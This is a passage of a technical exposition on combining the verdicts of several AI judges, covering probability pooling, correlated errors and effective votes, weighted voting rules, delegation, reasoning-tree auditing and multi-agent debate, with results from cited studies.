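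Judges who consult one another before reporting also share evidence. Easwaran and colleagues describe three people who give a proposition probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Pooling these multiplicatively gives 0.9. If the two who said 0.6 first update on each other's opinions, both move to 0.69. Pooling the three new reports then gives 0.95, because each of those two opinions counts twice. For judges who are only partly independent, they suggest using weights as exponents on the probabilities. If five judges provide as much evidence as three independent ones, each gets a weight of 3/5. Estimating how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated is harder, and is part of the study of weighted votes.

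Shared evidence is probably one reason simple averages do so well in practice. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of research, mostly on forecasts of quantities, and conclude that equal weights are hard to beat. They note that forecasters usually have overlapping information and similar methods, so their errors seldom cancel, and combining forecasts is then unlikely to help much.

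### How averaging can create a correlation

Averaging can also distort the relation between events. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people consider two coin tosses. One thinks each coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, and the other thinks 2/3. Both are sure the tosses are independent.

| | Both heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
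| Second person | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Linear pool | 5/18 | 4/18 | 4/18 | 5/18 |
| Multiplicative pool | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the linear pool, each coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so the chance of two heads would be 1/4 if the tosses were independent. The pool gives 5/18, or about 0.28. If the first coin lands heads, the pool's probability of heads on the second rises from 1/2 to 5/9, although both people consider the tosses independent. The multiplicative pool keeps them independent.

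The effect grows as the judges disagree more. If one AI judge gives two unrelated claims a probability of 0.9 each and another gives them 0.1 each, the linear pool assigns 0.5 to each claim and 0.41 to both being true. An overseer who multiplied the two pooled probabilities would get 0.25.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the average represents. Suppose the overseer believes that one of the two people has the right probabilities but has no idea which. If the first coin lands heads, that is evidence for the person who said 2/3, and the overseer should raise the probability of a second head to 5/9. If instead both people have useful evidence about the coins, the first result is no reason to change the probability for the second. The philosopher Carl Wagner replied to a similar example that one should obviously average the chances for each coin and then multiply. Easwaran and colleagues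 agree that this is sometimes right, but object that the linear pool provides no general way to tell when.

The multiplicative pool also has a weakness, because its result depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. Suppose one judge assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to an answer having no faults, minor faults and major faults, and another assigns 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying and rescaling gives minor faults a probability of 0.4. But if the overseer asks only whether the answer has minor faults, both judges answer 1/3, and the multiplicative pool gives 0.2. The linear pool gives 1/3 in both cases.

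Kevin McConway and Wagner independently proved that, when a question has three or more possible answers, weighted averages are the only pooling rules that make the pooled probability of each proposition depend solely on the judges' probabilities for that proposition. Keith Lehrer and Wagner then showed that if such a rule also gives zero to whatever every judge gives zero, it can preserve every independence between propositions that the judges all agree on only by adopting the same judge's probabilities every time. This closely resembles the results on majority votes, where treating each question separately also led to dictatorship.

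### Verdicts from a threshold

An overseer who needs a yes or no can accept a claim if its pooled probability is above some threshold. Suppose the pooled probability is 0.7 for each of the three criteria in the tax example, and the criteria are independent. The probability that the answer meets all three is then 0.343. With a threshold of 0.5, the panel concludes that the answer is accurate, complete and clear, but also that it does not meet all three criteria.

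A single judge with these probabilities would contradict itself in the same way. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will.

Raising the threshold prevents some contradictions but not all. With a threshold of 0.89 and 22 unrelated criteria, each with a 0.9 probability of being met, the panel accepts that the answer meets each criterion and also that it fails at least one, because the probability of at least one failure is 0.90. To rule out contradictions among k claims that cannot all be true, the threshold must be at least (k − 1)/k, the same fraction as when judges vote yes or no.

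Pooling can also create contradictions that no judge holds. Suppose three judges are each certain of how three answers rank from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The average probability is 2/3 that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. With any threshold below 2/3, the panel accepts all three claims, which cannot all be true.

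In *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, Wang and Kim (2023) ask whether a rule other than a threshold on the average probability could avoid this. They consider rules that turn any set of judges' probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs for the group. The rules must accept a claim if every judge is certain of it, reject it if every judge gives it zero probability, and decide each claim only from the judges' probabilities for that claim. The group must also accept whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

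For three or more judges and closely linked questions, the only such rules are oligarchies. An oligarchy accepts a claim only if every member of some fixed set of judges gives it a probability of exactly 1. If the rule must also treat all judges equally, that set has to be the whole panel, so the panel accepts only what every judge is certain of. An AI judge should hardly ever be completely certain, so such a panel would accept almost nothing. If the panel must also reach a consistent verdict on every question, no rule works.

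The theorems apply to rankings of three or more answers but not to a rubric in which an answer passes if it meets every criterion. For such a rubric, the panel can treat a criterion as unmet unless every judge is certain that the answer meets it. This rule always gives a complete and consistent verdict, but it would fail nearly every answer.

Another way to avoid contradiction is to choose the most probable combination of verdicts instead of deciding each claim separately. In the tax example, the answer meets all three criteria with probability 0.343, while each combination with exactly one failure has a probability of 0.147. The panel would therefore pass the answer without contradicting itself, but it would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. An overseer who can act on a probability is better off using the 0.343 than the pass verdict.

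### Measurements on pairs of language models

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested a form of the multiplicative pool on 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were exam questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and judgments of stance and hate speech. The two models in each pair answered alone, read each other's reasoning and answered again. A model's new answer replaced its first only if the model's confidence had risen enough. If the two final answers agreed, the system multiplied their odds. If they differed, it chose the more confident answer and divided that answer's odds by the other's.

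The researchers had already adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy, but the pooled confidence was still too high. They measured this with calibration error, sorting answers into groups by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect. They then fitted the discount w for each pair. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two reports of 0.7 pool to 0.75 instead of 0.845, which is about the value in the earlier table for a judge that copies the other judge half of the time.

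The discount reduced calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their words, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when they used the confidence estimates in the models' responses. The discount did not change which answers the system chose.

Calibration error was lower, averaging about 0.03 across the five datasets, when the researchers did not pool but used the confidence of whichever model had done better on validation data after the exchange. But pooled confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. With confidence derived from word probabilities, the pool's average Brier score was 0.206 after the discount, against 0.221 for the single model. Elahi and colleagues give no calibration figures for a simple average of the two confidences, so it is unclear from their study whether a linear pool would have done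 as well.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from pooling rather than from the exchange of reasoning. When the researchers pooled only the models' first answers, the system ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as it did with the exchange. The median loss on their main measure was 0.08 percentage points with one kind of confidence and 0.45 with the other. When they chose one model's answer after the exchange, without pooling, the losses were 4.1 and 2.1 points.

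In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied estimates that were badly overconfident to begin with. AI agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished code. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, but its estimates after the attempt averaged 73%. The researchers combined the estimates from before and after in three ways, with these calibration errors:

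| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| After the attempt | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Maximum | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The minimum was the best calibrated of the three combinations for every model, as one would expect when both estimates are too high, because it takes the lower one. It would do badly with the calibrated judges of the opening example, giving 0.3 whenever they disagreed, although half of those claims are true. The multiplicative pool, which Kaddour and colleagues did not test, would have made the overestimation worse, because it turns estimates of 0.70 and 0.73 into 0.86.

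The maximum had the worst calibration, but for two of the models it separated successes from failures best of the three. With GPT, a randomly chosen success had a higher maximum than a randomly chosen failure 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the minimum. With only 100 tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance. Still, an overseer who only wants to decide which tasks to check first has no strong reason to prefer the minimum.

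Changing the question helped more than any of the combinations. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the calibration error fell to 0.30 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.24 for Claude. Fitting a curve to actual outcomes reduced the error of GPT's ordinary estimates to 0.01.

A calibration error that low can be less impressive than it looks. GPT succeeded on about 35% of tasks, so a forecaster who gave every task a 35% chance would also be calibrated. That constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.23, which is better than the 0.31 achieved by the best of the agents' estimates and their combinations. The same holds for Gemini and Claude, so an overseer who knew only each model's past success rate would have made better forecasts than any of these methods.

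## Shared errors and weighted votes

Suppose three AI judges check a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and each judge is right 80% of the time. Two call the claim true and one calls it false. If the judges err independently, the claim is true with probability 0.8, as with each criterion in the tax example.

Now suppose the two judges in the majority are near-copies, such as two versions of one model, and practically always give the same verdict. Their two votes then carry only as much evidence as one. A judge with competence 0.8 says "true", another says "false", and the probability falls to

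(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

The loss is smaller if the second judge copies the first only some of the time and otherwise judges independently. If it copies half the time, the majority's answer has a 0.60 probability of being correct. The loss is larger if the near-copies are right only 75% of the time and the third judge 80%. The near-copies' shared answer then has a 0.43 probability of being correct, so the overseer should prefer the outvoted judge's verdict.

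### Why judges make the same mistakes

Every judge does worse on harder items, even if nothing else connects the judges. Language models also have a common background, because developers train them on much of the same public text and sometimes on the output of one another's models. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example from their comparison of rubric judges. The training code for one judge, Perplexity's Decider, uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data, and another judge was a close relative of that OpenAI model.

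The judges on a panel usually also read the same instructions, so a gap in the rubric can mislead all of them in the same direction. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, human raters put 36.3% of their marks for learners' essays in the top two levels, while none of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

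Better models do not necessarily make more varied errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 study in which Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

### The effective number of votes

To measure how much two judges share their errors, an overseer can record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. The correlation between the two judges' records, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. In the example of partial copying, φ equals the fraction of items on which the second judge copies the first.

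The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the actual panel's. Suppose each judge's record has variance v and every pair has correlation φ. The share of wrong votes on a panel of k judges is the average of k records. Its variance adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to φv, and divides by k²:

[kv + k(k − 1)φv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

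With n independent judges the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. For nine judges with an average correlation φ of 0.391, it gives 9/4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. If more judges with the same correlations joined the panel, the number of effective votes would approach 1/φ, which is 2.56 here, and never reach three.

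The formula assumes that every vote has the same weight. In the opening example, the two near-copies have a correlation of 1 and the other two pairs of judges have a correlation of 0. The average is 1/3, so the panel has 1.8 effective votes. If the overseer gives each near-copy half a vote, the panel has 2 effective votes. Weighting can't raise this to 3 because the panel has only two independent opinions.

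### Nine judges on four datasets

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

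Kohli then calculated how accurate the majority would have been if the judges had erred independently. Kohli sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty by how much the people disagreed, and measured how often each judge confused one answer with another at each level. A simulation drew each judge's vote separately at those rates, 10,000 times per pair. It predicted that the majority would be right on about 94% of pairs, but the real majority was right on 72.0%.

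The average judge was right on about 67.5% of the pairs, so the panel did improve on its typical member. It hardly improved on its best one, Qwen3-32B, which scored 71.8%. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses:

| | MNLI (main test) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
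| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

An overseer needs correct answers to find out which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice when those answers aren't available.

Agreement among the nine judges was much weaker evidence than Condorcet's jury theorem would imply. They were unanimous on 319 pairs in the main test and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on nearly all of them. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but did not all give the same wrong answer. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where at least one judge dissented.

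Ambiguous sentences explain part of this. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and there the "correct" answer may be little more than the most popular one. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Groups of ten people would have had between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three sentence datasets. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answer is defined as their most popular one, which limits how often they can be wrong together.

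Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.389 for pairs of judges from different developers and about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Repeated errors in other panels

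A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their three language models with Jev, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If they had erred independently, at the rates they showed on similar items, the figure would have been 50.3%. The median of the three models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items.

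These were Jev's worst cases. The language models repeated 58% to 68% of all Jev's errors, depending on the dataset, compared with the 27% to 54% expected if errors were independent. Human raters had also disagreed on many of the items Jev got confidently wrong, so the human mark was itself open to question. Disagreement among raters does not explain the results for a separate set of 12 errors about health advice. Physicians had been unanimous on 11 of them, and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if errors were independent.

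Repeating one model adds even less than combining several. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by running the same judge several times on 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead. The Qwen3 models' errors correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 between runs, so five runs provide only 1.02 to 1.05 effective votes. The smallest model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because a single vote was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%.

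Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of such juries closely once they allowed for the correlation between votes. In their model, each item has its own probability that a vote on it is correct. When the correlation is high, this probability is close to 0 on some items and close to 1 on others, so more votes mostly repeat the first one. On the misleading pairs, the typical prediction error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a model that assumes independent votes.

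In the same model, if the three judges in the opening example each have competence 0.8 and every pair has a correlation of 0.391, like that of Kohli's panel, their majority is right 82.6% of the time. It would be right 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent. Adding more judges of the same kind never raises the majority's accuracy above about 85%.

### Weighting judges by their competence

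If the judges differ in competence, the overseer can give the better ones more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call their version Optimal Weight. A judge that is right with probability p, on questions with K possible answers, receives the weight

log[(K − 1)p / (1 − p)]

The rule adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. For yes-or-no questions, the weight is the logarithm of the judge's odds of being right, so adding weights is the same as multiplying odds. A judge with competence 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. Two judges with competence 0.8 have odds of 4 to 1 each, which multiply to 16 to 1. If these two both disagree with the first judge, the rule returns the first judge's answer, which has probability 19/35, or about 0.54, despite being the minority answer.

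Ai and colleagues prove that no rule using the same votes is right more often than Optimal Weight, provided the judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. If all the judges are equally competent, the best rule is an ordinary majority vote. Optimal Weight can return a minority's answer, but never one that no judge gave, because such an answer has no weight.

An overseer who doesn't know the correct answers can still estimate each judge's competence from how often the judges agree. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions independently. For each judge, let x = 2p − 1, where p is the judge's probability of being right, so x is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. If two judges agree on a share a of the questions, then 2a − 1 equals the product of their x values. The three pairs of judges give three such products, and the overseer can use them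 to work out all three x values.

For example, if the first two judges agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of the first judge's x is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so x is 0.8 and the judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two. The overseer has to assume that the judges do better than guessing, because judges who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree just as often.

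This calculation fails when two of the judges are near-copies of each other. Suppose two near-copies are right 70% of the time and always agree, and an independent judge is right 90% of the time. The independent judge agrees with each of the others on 66% of questions. The formula then gives the near-copies a competence of 100% and the independent judge a competence of 66%. Weights learned this way would make the panel follow the near-copies every time.

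### Learning the weights from many answers

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the best-known method of this kind in 1979, for human observers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each judge agrees with them. It then uses these estimates as weights to recalculate each answer's probability, re-estimates the judges' reliability from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

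Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, applied a simplified version to nine small models and 1,560 questions on general knowledge, science, everyday situations and mathematics. They learned the weights from half of the questions, without using the correct answers, and tested them on the other half. With one answer from each model, the weighted vote was 72.3% accurate, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote.

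They also ran each model eight times on every question, which showed how often it gave each answer. Adding up these shares across the models scored 71.4% with equal weights and 76.9% with learned weights. Weights based on the correct answers did no better than the learned ones, at 76.2%. The best single model scored 75.0%.

The weighted rule often overturned the most popular answer. On a third of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer was not the single most popular one. The majority vote got 6.2% of these questions right, by winning ties, while the rule with learned weights got 55.5% right. When the most popular answer was right, the weighted rule still returned it 95.7% of the time.

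With one answer per model, this rule can return only an answer that some model gave. When it instead adds up the share of each model's runs that gave each answer, it can return an answer that no judge holds. Suppose one model answers A in 60% of its runs and C in 40%, while another answers B in 60% and C in 40%. With equal weights, A and B each total 0.6 and C totals 0.8, so the rule returns C, although each model usually answers something else. In this experiment, such cases were not the main source of the gain. The right answer was already some model's first choice on 94.2% of questions, and adding up shares with positive weights could have made it win on only 95.8%.

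An overseer should not use the rule's own probabilities. The rule assigned its chosen answers an average probability of 0.991, but only 76.9% of them were right. The calculation treats the models as independent, but Rozza and colleagues found that they agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would. It also counts each of a model's eight runs as separate evidence. A version that allowed for several models choosing the same wrong answer was slightly less accurate.

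### Inverse Surprising Popularity

Ai and colleagues also propose a rule that uses agreement directly, without estimating competence. It adapts Surprising Popularity, an older method for choosing the answer that receives more votes than predicted.

Their version first measures, over many questions, how often each judge gives each answer, given another judge's answer. For a new question, it estimates for each pair of judges how likely the first would be to give a particular answer if the second had voted differently. Averaging these probabilities over the other judges, then summing over the panel, gives an expected number of votes for that answer. The rule returns the answer whose actual votes most exceed the expected number.

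In one example, two judges are always right and two guess. The two good judges say "yes" and the two guessers say "no", so a majority vote can only break the tie at random. But each good judge would never say "yes" if the other said "no", which lowers the expected number of "yes" votes to 1.67. "Yes" wins because it actually got 2. The adjustment is fairly cautious, however. If a third guesser also says "no", the expected number of "yes" votes rises to 2.25, which is more than the actual 2, and the rule returns the majority's wrong answer. Optimal Weight would still return "yes", the answer of the two good judges.

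The rule can return a minority's answer, but an answer with no votes can never win outright. Such an answer can't have more votes than expected, and the differences between actual and expected votes add up to zero across all answers, so some other answer must do at least as well. The rule is guaranteed to improve on the majority only on average, and this again assumes that the judges err independently given the correct answer.

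Ai and colleagues tested both rules on a panel of GPT-4o and three smaller models from other developers. The tasks were choosing the better of two responses, answering exam questions, and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health. For Optimal Weight they estimated each model's competence without correct answers:

| | Majority | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
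|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| Exam questions | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Dropping out | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The gains over the majority vote ranged from 0.5 to about 1.5 percentage points. They were larger on panels with weaker models, reaching 14.2 points in one case. On exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, Optimal Weight improved on the majority vote, with 24.8% right compared with 17.2%, but it was still wrong on about three quarters of them.

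### Delegation between samples of one model

A rule can also overturn the majority among repeated answers from a single model. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, ran a small Qwen3 model 128 times on each of 12,032 exam questions and divided the runs into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most frequent answer but keeps only part of its vote, and keeps more if its eight answers agree. It passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the rest, until every vote has settled on an answer.

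This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. On questions where fewer than 12 groups agreed, it corrected 366 of the majority's answers and replaced 185 correct ones with wrong ones.

On one philosophy question, the right answer won with 8.94 of the 16 votes even though only six of the 16 groups had chosen it. Those six had reached it by similar reasoning. The other ten chose a wrong answer, and their reasoning varied so much that more than half of the votes they gave away went to the six.

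Sakai and colleagues derived a condition for such reversals in a simplified case with two answers. Let the majority have k groups and the minority m, out of n. On each side, α is the share of its vote that a group keeps, r is (1 − α)/α, and λ is the share of the passed-on votes that goes to the other side. Writing A for the majority and B for the minority, the minority wins if

n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m

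For the philosophy question, the left side is about 5.4 and the majority's margin is 4. The condition predicted the result on 96.5% of the questions it applied to. It also shows that a majority can't lose if its groups are confident enough, which for a majority of twelve to four is guaranteed if they keep at least two thirds of their votes.

The method relies on consistency and similar reasoning as signs of a correct answer, but they are sometimes misleading. On an engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose a wrong one. The wrong groups were more consistent, so the method selected the wrong answer.

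An answer can win only if some group chose it. But when a minority of groups wins, the winning answer is probably not the one the model gives most often. In that case, the panel reports a verdict that its only member, the model, doesn't hold. In the philosophy question, the minority's answer was correct.

### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

Counting votes discards the reasons for them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares those reasons. The system divides each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree that branches wherever the models diverge. At each branching point, another model, the auditor, reads the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with the best facts and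 logic. The system follows that branch to the next disagreement and finally to an answer.

In one word problem about pizza, the auditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for different sizes and another that counted a person who should not have been included. Errors like these are easier to find in two or three steps than in several complete solutions.

The researchers also trained the auditor on cases with known answers, so that it would not simply prefer the more popular branch. The system was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, averaged over four benchmarks and four ways of organising the models' prior discussion. On school mathematics problems where only a minority of the models had the right answer, it recovered that answer 65.35% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a model that judged the complete solutions. Where the majority was right, the auditor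 kept the right answer 97.28% of the time.

The system can return an answer that only one model reached, but not an answer that none of them reached. Yang and colleagues note that the candidates must include a correct line of reasoning and that the auditor must be able to tell it apart from the wrong ones. The gains also shrank with better models. On the mathematics problems, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model and only 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest.

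### Why some panels gain more from weights than others

Kohli's results look much less encouraging. The Dawid–Skene method lowered the nine-judge panel's accuracy by 1.3 points on the main test and 0.1 on SNLI, raised it by 0.8 on AlphaNLI and left it unchanged on RewardBench. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on the main test and nothing elsewhere. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the real majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

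The contrast comes partly from how Kohli reports the result. On AlphaNLI, the rules recovered 11% of a 7.6-point gap, or about 0.8 points, which is within the range that Ai and colleagues found with their stronger models. Ai and colleagues compared their rules with the majority, whereas Kohli measures how much of the benefit of independence the rules recover, so both results can be true of the same panel.

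The judges' competence matters more. In the main test, Kohli's nine judges had error rates between 28% and 36%, so their weights were nearly equal. The four best judges together had less weight than the other five, and any three had less than any four, so the answer with the most votes still won when votes were spread over three answers. Weighting by accuracy could therefore only break ties, and just 11 of the 1,000 pairs were tied.

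Rozza and colleagues' models ranged from 24% to 75% accuracy. On a question with four options, the formula for Optimal Weight gives the best of them more weight than the four weakest combined. Majority voting does badly on such a panel because poor models can outvote good ones, and weighting mostly corrects for this. With one answer from each model, learned weights raised accuracy 9.3 points above the majority vote, but the panel was still less accurate than its best model. When the rule added up shares instead, learned weights raised accuracy 5.5 points above equal weights, and the panel was about 2 points more accurate than its best model. Most of those 2 points came from mathematics, where the best model overall was fairly weak and others were better.

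Shared errors also explain why knowing which judge is best may not help a weighted vote. On SNLI, one of Kohli's judges was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel, but weighting votes by accuracy gained nothing because the other judges could still outvote it together. Kohli also tried giving less weight to judges who err together. This closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel 2.5 points less accurate than a plain majority on AlphaNLI, so it is hard to rely on.

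This limit does not apply to delegation or auditing, because both use more than the votes. Delegation also uses a model's consistency and reasoning, and an auditor adds a new judgment. However, an auditor from the same background as the panel may accept the same faulty step. The auditing experiments used small models, and three of the four benchmarks in the main comparison were mathematical, with steps that an auditor can often check. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether auditing would work for judgments of tone or completeness.

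Before choosing a rule, an overseer can have people label a few hundred items, then use the labels to measure each judge's accuracy and the correlations between judges. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 to 300 items. If the judges are about equally good and err together, changing the weights is unlikely to help, and a smaller panel may do nearly as well. The three least correlated of Kohli's nine judges had 1.95 effective votes, about as many as an average panel of five. Low correlation is not enough by itself, though, because the errors of a judge that guesses at random also have a low correlation with the other judges' errors.

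## Judges that discuss before they vote

Suppose three AI judges check the total on an invoice. The goods cost 100 euros, and after a discount of 10, a delivery charge of 5 and a surcharge of 20, the correct total is 115. The first judge overlooks the discount and gets 125, the second overlooks the delivery charge and gets 110, and the third overlooks the surcharge and gets 95. A vote on these totals has no winner. But if the judges read one another's calculations, each can find the item it missed, and all three can agree on 115, which none of them gave at first.

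Voting on each item separately would also produce 115, because two of the three judges included each one. Discussion can reach the same number without anyone dividing up the problem beforehand.

In multi-agent discussion, models read one another's answers and revise their own before a final vote. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although nobody assigns the models opposing sides. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested a procedure in which each model first answers alone. In each later round, every model receives the question, its own previous answer and the other models' previous answers, and they all answer again at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, the system takes a majority vote.

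Yes-or-no questions leave less room for a new answer. If the judges disagree at the start, both answers already have a supporter. The panel can end on an answer that nobody gave at first only if all the judges start with the same answer and most of them later switch.

### Three judges who changed their minds

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of fact-checking, describes a case of this kind. Its system splits a long text into separate claims. Three evaluators with different roles, all able to search the web, then judge each claim true or false over two rounds, and the majority decides.

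One claim stated, in garbled English, that the MMR and chickenpox vaccines are live but weakened. This is true, but the evaluators playing a member of the public, a scientist and a news author all called it false because they found the wording misleading. In the second round, the public evaluator withdrew its objection as too picky and called the claim true. The scientist agreed with the public evaluator, the news author agreed with the scientist, and the system returned "true".

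One evaluator changed its answer although nobody had argued for the other side, and the other two followed. In the invoice example, by contrast, each judge supplied a missing piece. The first answers here were not independent, because evaluators in this system speak in turn and can read earlier statements. The scientist and the news author may have taken the original objection from the public evaluator. Only the first speaker answered alone, and one run doesn't show whether "false" was its usual answer. If it would normally have called the claim true, the discussion only corrected an unusual first answer.

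Ning and colleagues present the case as one of several interesting ones and don't count how often such reversals happen. A second round helped overall. On one dataset, removing it lowered the system's F1 score for false claims from 0.73 to 0.64. That score combines the share of false claims the system caught with the share of its "false" verdicts that were right. Another version of the system ends the discussion if the evaluators agree in the first round, which would have left the vaccine verdict at "false". That version generally did slightly worse than the others, mainly because, according to Ning and colleagues, when the evaluators agreed on a wrong verdict in the first round, no later round corrected it.

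### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the average effect of discussion with an urn model. Each judge has an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The probability that the judge gives an answer equals the share of balls in that answer's colour. After each round, the judge adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has just read, including its own.

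Suppose three judges each start with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. The table shows what happens after they read one another's first answers:

| Correct first answers | Probability | Each judge right in the next round | Majority right in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 | 0.684 |
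| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 | 0.316 |

Averaged over the four rows, a judge's probability of being right is still 0.6. The same holds for any number of balls. If an urn has S balls, of which a share p are for the correct answer, and the judge reads N answers, it adds Np correct balls on average. The expected new share is

(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Individual discussions move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

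The vote becomes slightly less accurate in this example. The majority is right with probability 0.648 before the discussion and 0.642 after one round. The judges have all added the same balls, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

In the example, when discussion is neutral, all three judges begin wrong and a majority is right in the next round on 2.0% of questions, while all three begin right and a majority is then wrong on 3.4%. A verdict that no judge gave at the start is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, because the judges begin unanimously right more often than unanimously wrong. When three wrong answers do turn into a correct verdict, every judge already held that verdict in the sense that each would give it 60% of the time if asked alone.

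The result depends on two main assumptions. First, the judges must count answers, giving each the same weight and ignoring the reasons for it. Second, a judge's probability of being right must equal the average among the judges it reads, as it does at the start for copies of one model that all read one another. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for a collective measure of belief in mixed groups. The first assumption fails for the invoice, where the calculations would reveal each judge's mistake. The urn model leaves those calculations out, so reading three wrong totals makes 115 less likely in that model.

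Still, the model fits Choi and colleagues' experiments fairly well. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and compared a vote on the first answers with nine forms of discussion:

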